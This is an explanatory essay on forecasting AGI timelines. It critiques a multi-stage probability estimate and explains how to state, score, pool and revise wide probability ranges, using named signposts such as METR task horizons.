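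Another objection was that the list mixes up logical conditions with the order of events. If the five technical steps have all succeeded, transformative AGI more or less exists, and it is too late for a war to prevent it. Sanders clarified that the technical steps give the chance of success without derailments, and the rest give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world otherwise on course. This structure is sound, and the full formula uses it. But the war estimate doesn't quite fit it, because a world on course for transformative AGI would be expanding chip production enormously, probably in many countries, and would depend less on Taiwan. Sanders accepted that the estimate may have relied too much on where factories are today.

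### Routes that the list leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions can produce an estimate that is too low, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky called *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance and got about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived five stages would have shown unexpected strength, so his chance of passing the sixth should have been higher than 50%. Yudkowsky also warned that people forget alternative routes, and so treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.

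Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that a couple of failures don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely predict how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage, and this works reasonably well. The comparison favours the method more than it should, because a business can measure how many people pass each stage and every customer has to pass them all, and neither is true of AGI.

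Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge and argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes. They also said they had adjusted later probabilities to account for success at earlier steps, for example by raising the risk of war, and cited their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the framework can produce high numbers. It can, but their numbers for 2043 could still be wrong.

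Their list has an important asymmetry, because it includes five ways events could derail AGI and none in which they could put it back on track. An international race, a surge of investment or an expensive early AGI that is good at research could each do that. Suppose there are three such boosts, each with an independent 5% chance of being enough by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 14%, which raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to between 14% and 15%. When a commenter suggested a calculation like this, Sanders agreed that it was reasonable and that the paper had given such scenarios no explicit probability.

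The higher figure isn't reliable either. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the chance of each and gets a total that is far too high. If each of the three boosts has a 1% chance instead of 5%, the overall estimate is only about 3%. Nobody has good enough evidence to distinguish 1% from 5% for events like these. A forecaster who uses a long list should therefore also estimate the total directly and, if the two totals differ, look for the reason.

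### How the 0.4% looks in late 2026

The forecast has sixteen years left to run, so nobody can score it yet. None of the wars, pandemics or depressions on the list has derailed AI since the paper came out in June 2023, but that is weak evidence against the derailment estimates, because even a 4.9% annual risk of derailment would leave an 84% chance of none so far.

The paper's technical forecast has fared worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that early AI would greatly speed up the development of better AI, mainly because steam engines, electricity and chip-design software had all helped to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the company's research considerably. Many experts have noticed, and according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines in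 2025 gave way in early 2026 to many predictions that an intelligence explosion was imminent. The paper's other argument, that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, has held up better, since AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP.

LEAP's forecast offers a rough comparison. Its definition of AGI doesn't require robots or a vast expansion of chip production, and removing those two steps raises the paper's estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. Interpolating between LEAP's dates gives about 25% by the start of 2043. The definitions also differ in other ways, including LEAP's looser cost limit, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most of the gap comes from the paper's low estimates for algorithms, learning and cost. These steps overlap too much to justify multiplying their probabilities as if each were a separate requirement.

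## Stating and revising a wide range of estimates

A combined forecast is a curve covering a century or more, but most people will hear only a sentence or two about it. Those sentences have to be precise enough for people to plan around and check later.

### A weak statement and a good one

Suppose a forecaster holds the invented timeline from the combined calculation, with the central estimates for collapse and human limits. One way to report it is:

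> Strong AI will probably arrive around 2041, although there is a lot of uncertainty.

Almost any outcome would be compatible with that sentence. It doesn't define strong AI, and a reader can't tell whether the forecaster would be surprised by 2030 or by 2090. A usable version of the same forecast takes a paragraph:

> This forecast dates from December 2026. Strong AI means a system that can do the intellectual work of 95% of occupations at least as well as the median professional, whether or not its developer sells it. The chance that it exists is 10% by 2028, 50% by 2041 and 90% by the 2130s, and there is a 1% chance that nobody ever builds it. These figures allow for a collapse of civilisation but assume no deliberate slowdown. A 30% chance of a ten-year pause would move the 50% date to about 2045. Strong AI could arrive early because the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing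 rapidly, and there are signs that AI is speeding up its own development. But AI is still weak at work that calls for judgement, and training might stall, so the forecast also includes much later dates.

The definition of AGI matters more as AI improves. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, even people who are relatively sceptical of the danger from AI now have timelines such as ten years, five years or "negative two months". People who give the last answer think AGI is already here, so we can no longer learn much about what they expect to happen by asking when it will arrive.

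Readers can use the reasons behind a forecast to judge which news should change it. Scott Alexander's statement on Astral Codex Ten is a good example. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, then sorts his reasons by the dates they support. AI speeding up its own development would bring the date forward. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay it, and so could AI's poor memory, if the current workarounds stop being good enough. His main reason for dates after 2045 is the chance of being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

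Alexander also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that point, and a 50% chance that it will in less than ten. Someone choosing a career needs this estimate as much as the forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### The argument from disagreement

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued for wide ranges in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, and their views have not converged as new evidence has come in. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time.

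Ord also points out that even experts known for confidence have wide distributions. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the same forecast by American presidential terms, which put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

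Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a July interview in which he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. Much of the probability he gives to later dates comes from skills that a computer can't check. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and learn from the correct answers, but learning to run a café the same way might require running 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

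The argument from disagreement is good, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be. Some of the disagreement is only about definitions, and the forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give each forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043, and someone who thinks later evidence has undermined their method should give their forecast less weight than one from November 2026. Ord's essay and interview also came before METR's study of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

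### Muehlhauser's 70% rule

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he didn't think anyone could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Under these limits, a reasonable forecast made in 2013 would give AI a less than 70% chance of arriving by 2043 and a more than 30% chance of arriving by 2113.

The rule allows a great deal of disagreement. One person could be 69% sure that AI would arrive before 2043, and another 69% sure that it would arrive after 2113, without either breaking the rule. Ord's argument is stricter, because each would have to take the other's view into account.

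If the 30 years start in 2026, they end in 2056. LEAP's experts gave AGI a little under a 50% chance of arriving by then, which is within the limit. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 is well outside it, with about a 90% chance of arrival within roughly 25 years.

That doesn't make Kokotajlo overconfident, because Muehlhauser based the limit on the evidence available in 2013. He knew of no measure of software progress that was predictable enough to extrapolate and also showed how close strong AI was. METR's time horizons partly provide such a measure, so 70% confidence that strong AI will arrive within 30 years is now defensible. It has become harder to justify 70% confidence that it is more than a century away.

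### Whether to plan mainly for early arrival

Ord thinks a wide range should make people more willing to start long projects. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

Some people who accept the wide range still think most work should focus on early arrival. They argue that if strong AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared for it, so each person's contribution will count for more. The world will also look much as it does now, which makes planning easier. They add that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while long projects are often useless if it comes early.

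Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two quantities that this debate tends to mix up: how likely each arrival date is, and how much good someone's work would do if AI arrived then. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, and each kind of work helps only in its own case, work aimed at early arrival is the better choice when:

(value of early work if AI comes early) / (value of late work if AI comes late) > (1 − *p*) / *p*

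With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the early work has to be more than four times as valuable, while at 50% it only has to be slightly more valuable. People who agree on the timeline can therefore still disagree about what to do, and better forecasting wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Ord argues that people should specialise, so that someone prepares for each plausible date without any individual having to prepare for all of them. Zvi similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

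Forecasters should report how probable early arrival is separately from how much attention it deserves. Early arrival may deserve extra attention because it is dangerous, but the danger doesn't make it more probable. If forecasters quietly move their dates forward to encourage preparation, readers who then allow for the danger themselves will count it twice.

### When one year stands for the whole curve

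In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". It did mention that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to several similar reports, including one in the Guardian with almost the same headline.

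The main mistake was to compare the scenario's 2027, an old mode (the single most likely year), with the group's new medians. Several articles also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Eli Lifland's.

The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the reports implied. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing a mode with a median can also suggest a delay when no forecast has changed. Lifland's median was already 2031 when the scenario came out, so a reporter who compared it with the 2027 in the title could have wrongly reported a four-year delay even then.

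Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They may be inviting the same confusion again with their November update, because people will remember its title if the forecast is wrong. According to its title, it looks as if the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", but in the text they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

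Other single dates come with no probability. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI could arrive within two to three years, meaning late 2028 or 2029, after saying five to ten years the previous December. The Tom's Guide headline, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), kept only the earlier year. Hassabis has clearly become more optimistic, but nobody can work out by how much, because "could" is compatible with a 10% or a 60% chance.

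### Ranges, words and trust

Forecasters sometimes give a single year because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make their audience trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 4,249 people, in which the effect on trust depended on how the uncertainty was expressed. Some participants read only an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

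| Added to the figure | Fall in trust in the number | Fall in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | 0.15 standard deviations | 0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The weak statement's "although there is a lot of uncertainty" may be the worst choice, since it reduces trust without showing how uncertain the date is. Participants who saw the word "estimated," by contrast, thought the number no less certain than those who saw the number alone did. The researchers also tested a range on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, who noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

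These were figures about the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave some of their 2,309 British participants a projection of about 591 Covid deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But they also cite an earlier study in which a range for future Covid deaths lowered trust in scientists.

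None of the ranges in these experiments was as wide as an AI timeline's, which can run from two years to a century. Readers may also not take in how wide such a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around the unemployment figure, people's impression of how uncertain it was hardly changed. A forecaster should therefore explain what the width means, for instance by saying that strong AI could arrive before the next presidential election or after everyone now in office has died.

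Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them so differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that a report he and his colleagues wrote in 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all of them had approved the phrase. In a November 2026 warning quoted by Mother Jones, Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. Readers could likewise take that to mean 5% or 40%.

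The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, deals with this by giving its words for probability fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Its best estimate in 2021 was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

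David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's fixed meanings for probability terms in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words. AI forecasters could copy both the IPCC's nested ranges and its separate rating of confidence. A forecaster might give strong AI a 50% chance by 2041 with low confidence, because the methods behind that figure disagree by decades.

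### How wide is too wide

A forecaster who has learned to distrust narrow ranges could overcorrect and make the range enormous. The logarithmic score discourages both mistakes. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

A forecaster loses 1 point for giving 50% to the outcome that happens, 2 points for giving it 25% and 6.6 points for giving it 1%. The penalty for giving it 0% is infinite, so nobody should rule out an outcome they can't prove impossible.

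Three forecasters give different estimates of when strong AI will arrive. One is 80% sure that it will arrive by 2030. Another uses the invented timeline. The third claims to know nothing and spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years.

| Strong AI arrives in | Confident: chance given (penalty) | Invented timeline: chance given (penalty) | Thousand years: chance given (penalty) |
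|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 80% (0.3) | 25% (2.0) | 0.4% (8.0) |
| 2031–2040 | 17% (2.6) | 24% (2.1) | 1% (6.6) |
| 2041–2060 | 2% (5.6) | 20% (2.3) | 2% (5.6) |
| 2061–2100 | 0.5% (7.6) | 17% (2.6) | 4% (4.6) |
| Later or never | 0.5% (7.6) | 14% (2.8) | 92.6% (0.1) |

If the invented timeline's probabilities are right, its average penalty is 2.3, compared with 4.2 for the confident forecaster and 5.5 for the one who claims ignorance. Spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years amounts to being over 90% sure that strong AI won't arrive this century, so it is less modest than it sounds.

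When in doubt, a forecaster should err towards a range that is slightly too wide, because moderate extra width lowers the score only a little. Someone who could have spread the probability over ten years but spreads it over twenty gives each year half as much and loses one point. Someone who wrongly confines nearly all of it to the next few years can lose five or more.

Each forecaster can be scored only once on when strong AI arrives, and luck would strongly affect that score. Scores become informative when the same people also forecast things that happen every year, such as benchmark results and company revenues, although those forecasts are still short-term.

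### Pooling several people's forecasts

MIRI's essay quotes the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who advise that the average of a set of forecasts is often more accurate than the vast majority of the individual forecasts. Before averaging timelines, the organiser has to convert them to the same milestone and assumptions, because the average of a date for AI researchers and a date for robot electricians would not be a forecast of either.

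The organiser should then average probabilities, not dates. Suppose one person is nearly sure that strong AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is nearly sure that it will arrive between 2055 and 2065. The average of their medians is about 2045, a year both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability they give to each year produces a curve with two humps, which shows their disagreement.

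If three people put the chance of strong AI by 2030 at 60%, 20% and 5%, the simple average is 28%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 21% here because it is more sensitive to the very low estimate. A simple average never has a higher logarithmic penalty than the individual estimates have on average. If strong AI arrives by 2030, the three people's penalties average 2.5 and the 28% forecast's penalty is 1.8. If it doesn't, theirs average 0.57 and the 28% forecast's is 0.48.

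Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes move the average forecast further from 50%. This makes sense when the forecasters have different information. If three people have independent clues and each clue alone would justify 70%, the clues together justify more than 70%. But people who forecast AI mostly read the same METR reports and company announcements, and many adjust their estimates towards one another's before publishing. An organiser should therefore collect their forecasts before they talk to one another, and not adjust the average.

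The choice of forecasters can matter more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. People working on general AI have tended to give much earlier dates than other AI researchers, so a pool made up mostly of them will give an early date whatever the formula. Ord suggests that mixing three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, would be reasonable. By March 2026 Kokotajlo, who had given the earliest dates, had moved them later, and Erdil, who had given the latest, had moved them earlier, as one would expect if the mixture was better than either extreme. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again.

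### When the early years pass

If 2030 ends without strong AI, the forecaster has to remove the probability given to the years up to then and scale up the rest. With *F*(*t*) as the original chance of arrival by year *t*, and *s* as the year that has just ended, the new chance is:

(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

| By the end of | Forecast made in 2026 | Same forecast if strong AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 |
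|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 0% |
| 2040 | 49% | 32% |
| 2060 | 69% | 59% |
| 2100 | 86% | 81% |
| Ever | 99% | 98.7% |

Four years without strong AI push the median back by thirteen years, from 2041 to 2054. This revision follows from the original curve, which gave a 75% chance that 2030 would pass without strong AI, though a critic would probably take it as proof that the forecaster keeps postponing the date. A forecaster can avoid some of the embarrassment by publishing the revised median in advance.

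This calculation uses only the fact that strong AI hasn't arrived. Over the years, forecasters will also see how fast AI is improving, and that evidence can easily matter more. If AI were doing most of its developers' research by the end of 2030, the median should probably be much earlier than 2054.

Forecasters normally expect to become more certain as evidence comes in, but their range of estimates can also widen. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that this is most likely when progress is slower than expected. Forecasters then shift probability to later decades, when computing power and research staff will probably be growing more slowly, so the same amount of remaining progress could take anywhere from a few years to many.

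### Signposts to name in advance

People can easily explain any news as what they expected all along. Naming the signposts beforehand makes that harder. A good signpost is an outcome that people will soon be able to measure and that is more likely if strong AI arrives early than if it arrives late, or the reverse. The figures below extend trends from late 2026 to the end of 2027.

| Signpost | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
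|---|---|---|
| Length of METR's tasks that models complete half the time | about 350 hours | about 110 hours |
| Length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | about 4 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Choice of research problems | AI's proposals are as useful as an experienced researcher's | people still supply nearly all the important ideas |

The figures for METR's tasks assume a doubling time of either 3.6 months or 196.5 days. The figures for OpenAI start from the 16 minutes implied by its October data and assume either the same 3.6-month doubling time or the much slower growth between March and October. The OpenAI measure is the more useful of the two because its fast and slow predictions differ by a factor of ten. It is also the kind of evidence Naam thinks forecasters should rely on, because it comes from real work.

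Research judgement is the hardest of the three to measure. P-Zero Research's TasteVal test compares models with 24 human experts on eight tasks drawn from AI development. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that models' scores for research taste have doubled about every three months since December 2025, and that the best model beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. This helped persuade Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that AI is more likely to become fully able to improve itself in 2027 than in 2028. But the test covers only designing experiments and interpreting their results, so a similar result on choosing the problem would be a much stronger sign of early arrival.

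The forecaster should also decide in advance how far each signpost would move the forecast. The invented timeline gives about a 37% chance of strong AI by 2035. Suppose that OpenAI's agents have a 50% chance of reaching four hours by the end of 2027 if strong AI is coming by 2035, and a 15% chance if it isn't. If they reach it, the chance of strong AI by 2035 becomes:

(37% × 50%) / (37% × 50% + 63% × 15%) ≈ 66%

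If they don't, it falls to 26%. The agents have a 28% chance of reaching four hours, so the average of 66% and 26%, weighted by 28% and 72%, is 37% again, as it should be.

Later developments could change how likely distant dates seem. Ord thinks that if larger models and better training haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, strong AI may need new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. An invasion of Taiwan or an agreement to pause development would also change the forecast, though neither would be evidence about how hard strong AI is to build.

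Two forecasters who disagree can still agree on signposts. MIRI's essay describes Tetlock's version of this, adversarial collaboration, in which each side states beforehand how much it will change its belief if a test goes against it. Naam and Lifland's group could try it with OpenAI's agents. If the agents still couldn't reliably finish half-hour tasks at the end of 2027, Lifland's group would have to move its forecast much later. If they could reliably finish four-hour tasks, Naam would have to move to earlier dates.
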